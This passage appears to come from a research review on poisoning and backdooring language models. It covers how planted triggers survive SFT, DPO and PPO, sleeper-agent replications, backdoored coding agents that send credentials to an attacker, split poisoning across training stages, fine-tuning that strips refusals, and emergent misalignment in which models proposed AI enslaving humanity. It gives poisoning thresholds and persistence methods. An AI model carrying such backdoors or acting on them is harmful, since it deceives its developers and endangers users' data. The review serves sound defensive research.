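Zhang and colleagues tested the web poster's version of the attack from beginning to end. They pretrained OLMo, an open model, at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then applied SFT and DPO, using one public dataset of helpful conversations and the safety answers from Anthropic's preference dataset. They assumed the attacker did not know the chat format that the developer would later use.

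| Attacker's goal | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | In up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the private text in a prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

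Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for persistence, counting any attack that had a measurable effect after alignment. For the last goal, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of reading what the model wrote. A model can rank an answer higher without giving it much more often, as the BenchDoor experiment showed for DPO. The gibberish result is much stronger evidence because it comes from the model's actual output.

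They also tested how little poison could still produce gibberish after alignment. A rate of 0.001% was enough, while 0.0001% had no clear effect. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, those rates are 1 million and 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, and failed with 100, which would be about 168,000. The documents in the two studies differed in form, but both sets of results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this behaviour.

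The attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, so it probably didn't fail for lack of poison. Two other explanations are more plausible.

Safety training may have removed the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests because its examples teach the model to refuse such requests, and this refusal may partly carry over to requests with the trigger. The same examples contain nothing about gibberish or repeating the prompt, so training on them leaves those backdoors in place.

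The models may also have been too weak for the attack to work, since Zhang and colleagues used only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining data. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, unlike the clean models. The trigger evidently still had an effect after alignment, but it didn't produce usable harmful answers, as it might have in a more capable model. The experiment therefore shows that the attack failed on these models, but not that safety training erased the backdoor.

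### Simulated alignment

Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language-switching backdoors with a stand-in for safety training. German output represented harmful behaviour, so they fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. None of these questions included the trigger.

In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 such examples brought the ASR almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions. They also tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned the backdoor from fine-tuning datasets of 10,000 examples, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180. In these models, 50 to 100 examples of simulated alignment weakened the backdoor considerably, and at least 100 brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero.

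This test favours the defender because the training targeted exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A real developer would seldom think to train against sudden switches to German. The test better represents what happens to a backdoor for harmful compliance, because every developer already trains against harmful compliance.

Untargeted clean training lowered the ASR more slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text alone, the ASR fell gradually over more than 1,700 further steps. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they tested only three arrangements and could not explain the differences. In one of these experiments, the clean text also made the model respond less often to strings that resembled the trigger. Poison from early in pretraining may therefore become weaker but also harder to find. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning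 on many harmless examples after the poison eventually brought the ASR near zero.

### Why the results conflict

| | How the backdoor got in | Model | Later training | Planted behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data | Claude family | SFT, PPO and adversarial training | Insecure code or a hostile sentence | Largely survived |
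| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | OLMo, 0.6–7 billion parameters | SFT and DPO on public datasets | Four goals | Three survived; harmful compliance did not |
| Souly and colleagues | Poisoned batches in pretraining | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 2,000 targeted SFT examples | Switch to German | Almost disappeared |
| Souly and colleagues | 90 or 180 fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Up to 1,000 targeted SFT examples | Switch to German | Below 30% |

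The studies differ in every column of the table, so comparing any two rows can't isolate a cause. In the two smallest set-ups, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived in models no larger than the Pythia model that lost its German backdoor. Model size, the usual explanation, may play a part, but it doesn't account for this difference.

The amount of later training doesn't explain the pattern on its own either. Two thousand examples were enough to remove the planted behaviour from Pythia, while full SFT and DPO datasets left the gibberish backdoor almost untouched. The difference is that the later data opposed the planted behaviour in Pythia but didn't oppose the gibberish backdoor. By that reasoning, a backdoor for harmful compliance should be the easiest to remove, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment only that backdoor disappeared.

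Hubinger and colleagues' results fit this less well, because adversarial training opposed the planted behaviour and still failed to remove it. Their backdoors differ from the others most obviously in how much data the researchers used to plant them. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned its backdoor from at most 180 examples, while a later attempt to reproduce the sleeper agents used tens or hundreds of thousands.

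### Attempts to reproduce the sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the closest replication. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the trigger appeared. They updated all the weights, using 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger. By the end of training, every model gave the hostile response every time the trigger appeared.

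They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training changes how the model answers everything, and the researchers hoped that the change would extend to prompts with the trigger.

The researchers varied two details of how they planted the backdoor. In the "distilled" versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the training data, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. They also compared two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

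| Model | Normal answers | Optimizer | Ordinary SFT | Pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, which supports the original finding. But some results were the reverse of the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more durable, while here it made them less durable. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and was planted with the least data, even though the researchers found that more planting data generally made a backdoor harder to remove. They consider this weak evidence that smaller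 models are more robust to SFT, and point out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

"Removed" is also too strong a word for what pirate training did. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model at the wrong moment would have thought the problem solved. (Poison in a later training stage can also revive a backdoor from SFT.)

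The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. At one setting, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and in some models it might never have worked. High learning rates noticeably damaged the models' other abilities. The researchers think further training would restore most of what was lost, but they did not show this.

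The replication was not exact, because Hubinger and colleagues started from a model trained only to be helpful, whereas Llama had already gone through safety training. The researchers do not claim that the original study was wrong, and they predict that pirate training would have worked on its models too. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than the original study suggests. But ordinary SFT usually failed to remove the backdoor, so it seems fairer to say that durability is hard to predict.

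Other attempts suggest that backdoors can be easier to remove. The same researchers used ordinary SFT to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of the models' abilities. A personal blog post, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that small models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B lost their backdoors, and suggests that resistance emerges only at larger sizes. The post describes one person's informal experiment, so it is weak evidence, and the durable backdoor in Llama 8B counts against its suggestion about size.

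All of these attempts measure whether the model still misbehaves when the trigger is present. Some researchers instead look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity. This method can reveal a backdoor but doesn't remove it.

### Poisoned reasoning after preference training

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often teach them to do so with public datasets of worked solutions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned such a dataset by changing only the reasoning in some examples. The questions and final answers stayed correct. The attacker aimed to influence the model's answers on a topic the dataset did not cover, and needed no trigger beyond the topic itself.

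The main experiments used SFT on 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. After this training, Qwen2.5-14B recommended an invented chemistry textbook in 79% of answers about study materials. It promoted a particular internet privacy service in 69% of answers about online privacy, although the poisoned examples were about chemistry. Teaching the model a false idea was harder and succeeded 43% of the time on a related topic and 22% on an unrelated one. The training also raised the model's scores on maths and science benchmarks, which would encourage developers to use the data.

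Chaudhari and colleagues then tested whether later training would remove the textbook recommendation:

| Model and later training | ASR before | ASR after | MATH-500 score before | MATH-500 score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, SFT on clean data | 81% | 80% | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| 3B, one pass of DPO | 60% | 56% | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| 3B, two passes of DPO | 60% | 51% | 63.8% | 51.2% |

The attack still succeeded more than half the time after two passes of DPO. The fall from 60% to 51% could be partly chance, since there were only 100 test questions. The two passes together also lowered the model's maths score by a fifth, so DPO damaged useful skills at least as fast as it weakened the bias.

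However, as with gibberish, the planted behaviour survived training that had little to do with it. The DPO data consisted of 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions, with no safety examples and nothing about recommending textbooks. Training on preferences about product recommendations might well remove the bias, but a developer would first need a reason to look for it.

The experiment also shows how much the number of examples needed can vary. Ten were enough here, compared with 250 documents in pretraining. The model saw each of the ten examples three times, and each contained a long passage of reasoning.

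### Backdoors in software agents

Developers often build agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) from a model that someone else has trained. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens if the supplier of that model has planted a backdoor. Their agents fix bugs in software projects. When a trigger appears in a file or task description, the backdoor is meant to make the agent issue a command that sends login credentials to the attacker's server.

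The researchers also acted as the developer, training each model for its job on clean data, first with SFT on 5,000 records of agents working normally and then with GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. Every model started with an ASR of 100%, and the table gives the ASR after each stage. In the "prepared" versions, the supplier had done extra work before release to make the backdoor last.

| Model | Ordinary, after SFT | Ordinary, after GRPO | Prepared, after SFT | Prepared, after GRPO |
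|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

SFT removed most of the ordinary backdoor but never all of it. More SFT on the same data weakened it further in the 7B model but did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made almost no difference. That would be expected if the agents never misbehaved during GRPO, since the rewards would have had no bad behaviour to discourage. After GRPO, none of the models issued the malicious command on 100 test inputs without the trigger.

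In a second set of tests, with the trigger near the start of the task, the attack success rate sometimes rose during GRPO, from 6% to 12% in the ordinary 30B model and from 34% to 42% in the prepared 7B one. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so these increases could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would recur.

The prepared 7B model is the most worrying case, because after training about three quarters of the attacks still worked and the model fixed as many bugs as the ordinary backdoored one (9% of benchmark tasks). The 30B result is less convincing as a practical threat, because the backdoored versions solved only 5% to 7% of the tasks before the developer had done anything, compared with 33.7% for the clean model. A customer who ran a standard benchmark on such a model would have good reason not to use it.

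The developer's training taught skills and included no safety data, so the experiment doesn't show that the prepared backdoor would survive a serious attempt to remove it. But it does weaken any reassurance drawn from most of the other studies, which planted a backdoor without trying to make it persist, then checked whether it lasted. The supplier in this experiment explicitly aimed for persistence and raised the backdoor's success rate in all three models. An attacker with full control of the weights can be expected to do the same.

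The ASR here counts commands the model issued, not credentials stolen. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, stresses that the damage depends on what the surrounding software lets the agent do. A model on a machine without network access can't send data anywhere, even if it has a working backdoor. Developers who can't be sure they have removed a backdoor can therefore still limit the harm by restricting the agent's access to credentials and the network.

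## Attacks spread across several training stages

Most poisoning experiments corrupt one training stage and keep the others clean. Real pipelines get their SFT and preference data from different outside sources, and an attacker might reach both datasets. Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several stages contain poisoned data.

The researchers trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters, through three pipelines: SFT then DPO, SFT then PPO, and SFT then DPO then PPO. In most runs, the poisoned data in every stage used the same trigger and was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. This could be the work of one attacker with access to several datasets, or several cooperating attackers. In a separate test, the stages had different triggers, as they would if the attackers didn't know about each other.

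The poisoning rates are fractions of different totals, which matters when comparing them. The preference figures below assume that the experiments used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's dataset.

| Poisoned stage | The rate is a share of | 1% means |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The 4,500 refusal examples (of 24,500 in total) | 45 examples |
| DPO | The harmlessness pairs | About 425 pairs |
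| Reward model for PPO | The same pairs, which PPO reuses for its prompts | About 425 pairs |

To measure the ASR, the researchers read answers to 250 harmful requests and counted those that complied. Refusals and nonsense counted as failures. An answer that merely agreed to help counted as a success, so the ASR is a poor measure of how harmful the answers were. The researchers also scored the answers with a clean reward model to measure their harmfulness.

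### Clean preference training hides the SFT backdoor

After SFT with 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) poisoned, the attack success rate was above 90%, and the model gave almost no harmful answers without the trigger. DPO or PPO on clean data then brought the attack success rate close to zero. With DPO, it was 0% even when the SFT poisoning rate was 4%.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they trained directly against a planted behaviour. Training on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs has much the same effect here, because it teaches the model to prefer harmless answers when a request is harmful. A developer who ran only this test might conclude that the SFT data needs little protection.

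### Poison in both SFT and DPO

When the preference data was poisoned too, the attack worked again. These are the results for SFT followed by DPO, with the smallest Qwen3 model as the main example:

| SFT poison | DPO poison | Approximate number of poisoned examples | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

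Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5% and conclude that splitting the poison works better. The split attack also used about 30% fewer poisoned examples, so the comparison understates its advantage. They also describe the last row as a larger budget that achieved less, because its percentages add up to 2.5%. But that row contains the fewest poisoned examples of the three attacks that worked, which weakens the comparison.

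The split attack also reached a high attack success rate earlier in DPO training. Its final lead is less convincing, because 92.8% is 232 successes out of 250 prompts and another random seed might change the gap.

The clean reward model scored the triggered answers as more harmful when either poisoning rate rose, so both stages contributed. Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive, though not in the literal sense, because SFT poison has no effect when followed by clean DPO.

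The study calls its main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attacker looks negligible when tested alone. That describes the SFT attacker well, but not a DPO attacker who gets 92.8% without help. PoisonBench also suggests that a DPO attacker can succeed alone, since Fu and colleagues kept the SFT data clean and still planted strong backdoors in some models through DPO.

The 1.5% figure may not apply to other training recipes. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same preference dataset and the same $\beta$ of 0.1, but needed to poison about 4% to 5% of the pairs when they chose them at random. They used LoRA, whereas Sanderson and colleagues updated all the weights, and the two teams also used different models and measures of success.

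### Poison in both SFT and the reward model

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Clean PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor, and poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs after clean SFT gave an attack success rate near zero. Combining the two attacks largely succeeded on the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues call these effects complementary because the attack needs both parts.

The amount of SFT poison can be very small. With 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT data (about 23 examples) was enough to make Llama-3 8B's answers clearly more harmful with the trigger than without it. More SFT poison made the triggered answers even more harmful, even where the ASR hardly changed.

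The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the combined attack completely, even with 2% poison in the SFT data and 10% in the reward-model data. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this as a capacity threshold, meaning the attack fails on models below a minimum size. One resistant model is weak evidence for a threshold, and the same model readily learned the backdoor through DPO, so it wasn't too small to recognise the trigger. Fu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability across their 22 models.

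### Why the combination might work under PPO

The formula for the best policy under the KL penalty suggests a possible explanation, but this is an inference, not a finding of Sanderson and colleagues.

PPO's penalty measures distance from the model after SFT. If that model is poisoned, the penalty holds the policy close to a model that already misbehaves when the trigger is present. In the earlier example with clean SFT, a score advantage of $2\beta$ multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 7.4, which raised its probability from 1% to only 7%. If poisoned SFT has already raised that probability to 50%, the same advantage gives

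$$ \frac{0.5 \times 7.4}{0.5 \times 7.4 + 0.5} \approx 88\%$$

Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for PPO, so the advantage in this example is only 0.6 points.

PPO widens the gap because it learns from the policy's own answers. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 2,100 prompts in reinforcement learning contain the trigger. In one pass with one answer per prompt, a policy that complies half the time produces about 1,050 harmful answers for PPO to reinforce, while one that complies once in 10,000 times will most likely produce none.

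Clean PPO allows a rough check on this account. To reduce harmful compliance from 90% to 1% with $\beta = 0.3$, the clean reward model must score refusals about 2 points higher. A perfectly reversed reward model would raise compliance from 1% to 90%, so poisoning the reward model alone would succeed. It failed, so either the reversal was incomplete or compliance after clean SFT was far below 1%. From a starting rate of 0.001%, a complete reversal would leave compliance below 1%. Such a low starting rate seems plausible for a model trained on thousands of explicit refusals, but the explanation depends on it.

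The explanation also doesn't account for the smallest Qwen3 model. If SFT instilled the backdoor as strongly in that model as in the others, a poisoned reward model should have preserved it. Perhaps that model's reward model learned the reversal less well.

Two older attacks fit the general idea of spreading an attack across training stages. Wang and colleagues made a model's answers longer without poisoning the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. This was possible because their starting model, trained on 52,000 clean examples, already wrote some long answers.

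Baumgärtner and colleagues found signs that a successful attack depends on both the policy and the reward model. It helped if the policy already mentioned the target fairly often after SFT, but the reward model also generally had to prefer the attacker's answer in at least 82.8% of comparisons, although one attack succeeded with 71.4%. Their clean reward models preferred it much less often. These thresholds come from attacks that poisoned both stages, so they suggest that poisoning one stage complements poisoning the other, but they don't test this.

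*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) also offers some theoretical support. It analyses an attacker who creates preference data to steer training towards a chosen policy. Its results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, increasingly so as the attacker's target gets farther from the reference. An attacker who poisons SFT moves the reference towards the target before preference training begins.

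Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO resists a distant target better than DPO, though that result alone would suggest the opposite. This may be because PPO has difficulty discovering rare answers.

### The conflict with Rando and Tramèr

Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the same preference data. Their main runs also used poisoned SFT data, so the result doesn't prove that poisoning one stage is enough. Sanderson and colleagues' successful PPO runs also used poisoned SFT data.

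| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | Preferred answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Separate datasets, including 4,500 refusal examples |
| SFT poison with no preference training | No backdoor that worked on unseen prompts | ASR above 90% |
| 5% reward-model poison after clean SFT | Reported to work, without figures | ASR near zero |
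| 5% reward-model poison after poisoned SFT | Worked at 7 and 13 billion parameters | Worked on the larger models |
| Measure of success | Scores from a clean reward model | Compliant answers, counted by hand |

The two teams disagree only in the third row, where Rando and Tramèr's claim comes from a footnote. Both could be right if their starting models differed enough. Rando and Tramèr used conversations for SFT in which even the preferred answer was often not a firm refusal, so their clean starting model may have complied with harmful requests more often than the other team's.

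The poisoned SFT data may still have helped the attack in the main experiments, even though it produced no general backdoor on its own. In the formula for the best policy, the final odds of harmful compliance are proportional to the starting odds. If SFT poison raised harmful compliance from 0.1% to 1%, the change would be easy to miss in an average score, but it would make the final odds about ten times higher.

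The difference in measures might also explain part of the disagreement. A reward model can give a low score to a rambling answer that a human reader would count as nonsense, so an attack could succeed when judged by the reward model and fail when judged by a human.

One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train four versions of the same base model for each of two SFT datasets, one rich in explicit refusals and one without them. The four versions would combine clean or poisoned SFT with a clean or poisoned reward model. Researchers would keep the trigger, the preference pairs, $\beta$ and the number of PPO steps fixed, and train each version with several random seeds. They would also record how often each model complied with triggered requests before PPO.

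If the starting rate is what matters, poisoning the reward model alone should succeed after SFT on the data without refusals and fail after SFT on the data with them. If it fails after both, the footnote's claim probably depends on something else in Rando and Tramèr's set-up. Publishing the figures behind the footnote would be an easier first step.

### A clean DPO stage in the middle

The three-stage pipeline tests whether a backdoor planted during SFT can pass through clean DPO and become active again under poisoned PPO. In Llama-3 8B, clean DPO suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with 5% reward-model poison mostly failed to revive it. Poison added during DPO lasted better, and triggered and ordinary answers differed clearly late in PPO training. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. The largest Qwen3 model showed the same pattern.

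This result complicates another claim by Sanderson and colleagues, that clean preference training only deactivates the SFT backdoor. They base this on the sharp rise in ASR once the preference data contains poison. In the two-stage runs, however, the poisoned pairs were present throughout preference training. Those runs show that poisoned training can preserve a backdoor, not that it can revive one that clean training has already suppressed. The three-stage runs come closer to testing revival, and the backdoor did not return, at least with this amount of reward-model poison.

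*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) provides stronger evidence for revival. It retrained models on poisoned examples after various defences had suppressed their backdoors. After older defences, as few as 50 examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after a defence that removed particular directions from the weights, which suggests that the older methods had left part of the backdoor in place. Some of the recovery could still be new learning, and a comparison with a never-poisoned model would show how much.

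Developers also can't count on clean DPO to remove every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a trigger for a particular command by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. One version of the backdoor survived clean SFT, DPO and GRPO in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The attack counted as a success if any of 32 sampled answers contained the command, so even a model that produced it only 5% of the time would score about 80%.

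The clean DPO stage in Sanderson and colleagues' pipeline was unusually well suited to removing the backdoor, whereas ordinary preference data doesn't necessarily train a model against an odd command.

### Attackers who don't cooperate

Attackers with different triggers gave each other little help. An earlier paper, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), used the term "sequential poisoning" for independent attackers who poison separate parts of one dataset in turn, each with their own trigger. Sanderson and colleagues put the attackers in different training stages instead.

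Researchers poisoned 1% of the refusal examples in Llama-3 8B's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data with one trigger and 1% of its DPO pairs with another. A clean reward model then scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone, so the poison from the later training stage dominated.

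When 3% of the reward model's pairs were poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect under PPO and the other trigger had almost none. This comparison is less informative because the successful combined attacks usually poisoned 5% of the pairs. Each condition also had only 100 test prompts.

The combined attack therefore seems to need a shared trigger, which two independent attackers are unlikely to choose by chance. A single attacker who poisons a dataset that the developer uses twice is a more realistic threat. Rando and Tramèr's pipeline reused preferred answers for SFT, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues'. Taking preference and SFT data from separate sources, as Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend, would force the attacker to poison both. It would do little against an attacker who can succeed through DPO alone.

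### Testing the whole pipeline

Suppose one team at a company tests the SFT data and another tests the reward model, each keeping the other stage clean. The first team finds that clean PPO removes the backdoor even when 2% of the SFT data is poisoned. The second finds that poisoning 5% of the reward model's training data has almost no effect on the policy. Both results are correct, but the company could still train a backdoored model if both datasets contained poison with the same trigger, because neither team tested that combination.

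This conclusion is safer than any of the study's thresholds because it needs only one reliable counterexample. However, that counterexample comes from one research group and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The test requests came from the same collection as the refusal examples, which may have made the SFT backdoor look more general than it was. Hand scoring also required judgement on borderline answers, although the separate reward-model scores showed the same pattern. The comparison between DPO and PPO is weaker because PPO used LoRA and a $\beta$ three times as high.

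A full test of three stages, each either clean or poisoned, has eight combinations, and more if the poisoning rates also vary. A developer who can't run them all could first poison every stage with the same trigger, at the highest rates an attacker could plausibly reach. If the attack works, the developer could repeat the run with a different stage left clean each time to find out which datasets most need protection.

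## Adversarial fine-tuning after alignment

An attacker can also train a model on their own data after its safety training is over. This requires either an account with a fine-tuning service, where a company trains its model on data that customers upload, or a copy of an open-weight model.

Unlike someone who poisons a developer's own training run, an attacker who fine-tunes an aligned model can write the entire dataset, so no honest examples counteract the poisoned ones and the attack needs no trigger. It also reaches fewer people, because it changes only the attacker's copy of the model. The two attacks differ mainly in what the developer can still do about them.

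| | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training | The provider | The attacker |
| Who can inspect the data | The provider | Nobody but the attacker |
| Settings the attacker can choose | Few, sometimes only the number of passes | All of them |
| Filters on later prompts and answers | The provider can add them | None that the attacker can't remove |
| Withdrawing the altered model | Possible | Impossible |

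### How few examples undo refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat from its open weights, using 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer got the worst rating.

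| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. It took five weight updates on Llama-2. The test requests covered 11 kinds of prohibited use and didn't overlap with the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

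Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Another public set, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so a careless customer could make a model unsafe by accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may make it less harmless.

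### Why refusals come off so easily

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a later study led by the same researcher, proposes a more specific cause. It argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. On harmful answers, its token probabilities differed most from the base model's in the first few tokens. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin with a refusal.

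Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than to open with a refusal. People don't write demonstrations in which the model starts to comply with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the harmful continuation that the reward model would penalise.

An attacker has little to undo if safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. For example, if it cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the others alone, the answer becomes 500 times less likely, but restoring that one probability reverses the change. Supervised fine-tuning also produces the largest gradients on such unlikely tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four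 and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

To test the explanation, they designed a fine-tuning loss that protects the start of the answer. It multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\Big(\beta_t\big[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the protection is at that position. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The weight starts at 1. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, the weight falls to 0.02 if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 0.89 if $\beta_t$ is 0.1, so training soon stops changing the opening but can go on changing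 the rest of the answer.

With this loss, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6% in Llama-2, compared with 88.9% after normal fine-tuning. In Gemma, the rate was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. On three ordinary tasks, the models scored within about four points of their results after normal fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 on examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an attacker forced the first five tokens of an answer, the attack success rate was 2.8% for this version, compared with 42.1% for the original. Harmful fine-tuning still broke the new version's safeguards, though often less completely.

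More recent work suggests ordinary training still has this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models. It also resisted forced openings better, but that is a different test from harmful fine-tuning.

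### What a fine-tuning service can check

A provider can impose a protective loss because it runs the training. An attacker with open weights will simply use the ordinary one.

A provider can also screen the data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 21 of their 100 harmful answers, and the fine-tuning service accepted all 100 examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when they gave it the usage policy. They also wrote a small dataset that passed every filter they tried and still undid the model's refusals.

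Mixing safety examples into the customer's data helped more. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, even 1,000 safety examples only reduced the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%.

Testing the finished model catches a crude attack but can miss a backdoor. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests, and to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a trigger.

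These figures describe OpenAI's service in 2023, a year before its checks disabled some of Bowen and colleagues' models. Outsiders can judge today's screening mostly by which datasets it accepts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's service, which accepted the dataset even though the data was already well known for making models misbehave.

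### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The dataset comes from Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They published a fuller account in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security vulnerabilities. According to a summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were also misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them. Some of the misaligned answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained harmful or violent advice. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% figure doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave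 in everyday use.

Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code. In a second control, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misalignment didn't appear. The vulnerabilities alone therefore can't be the cause, and the apparent intent behind them seems to matter.

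The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Those models became misaligned only with the trigger.

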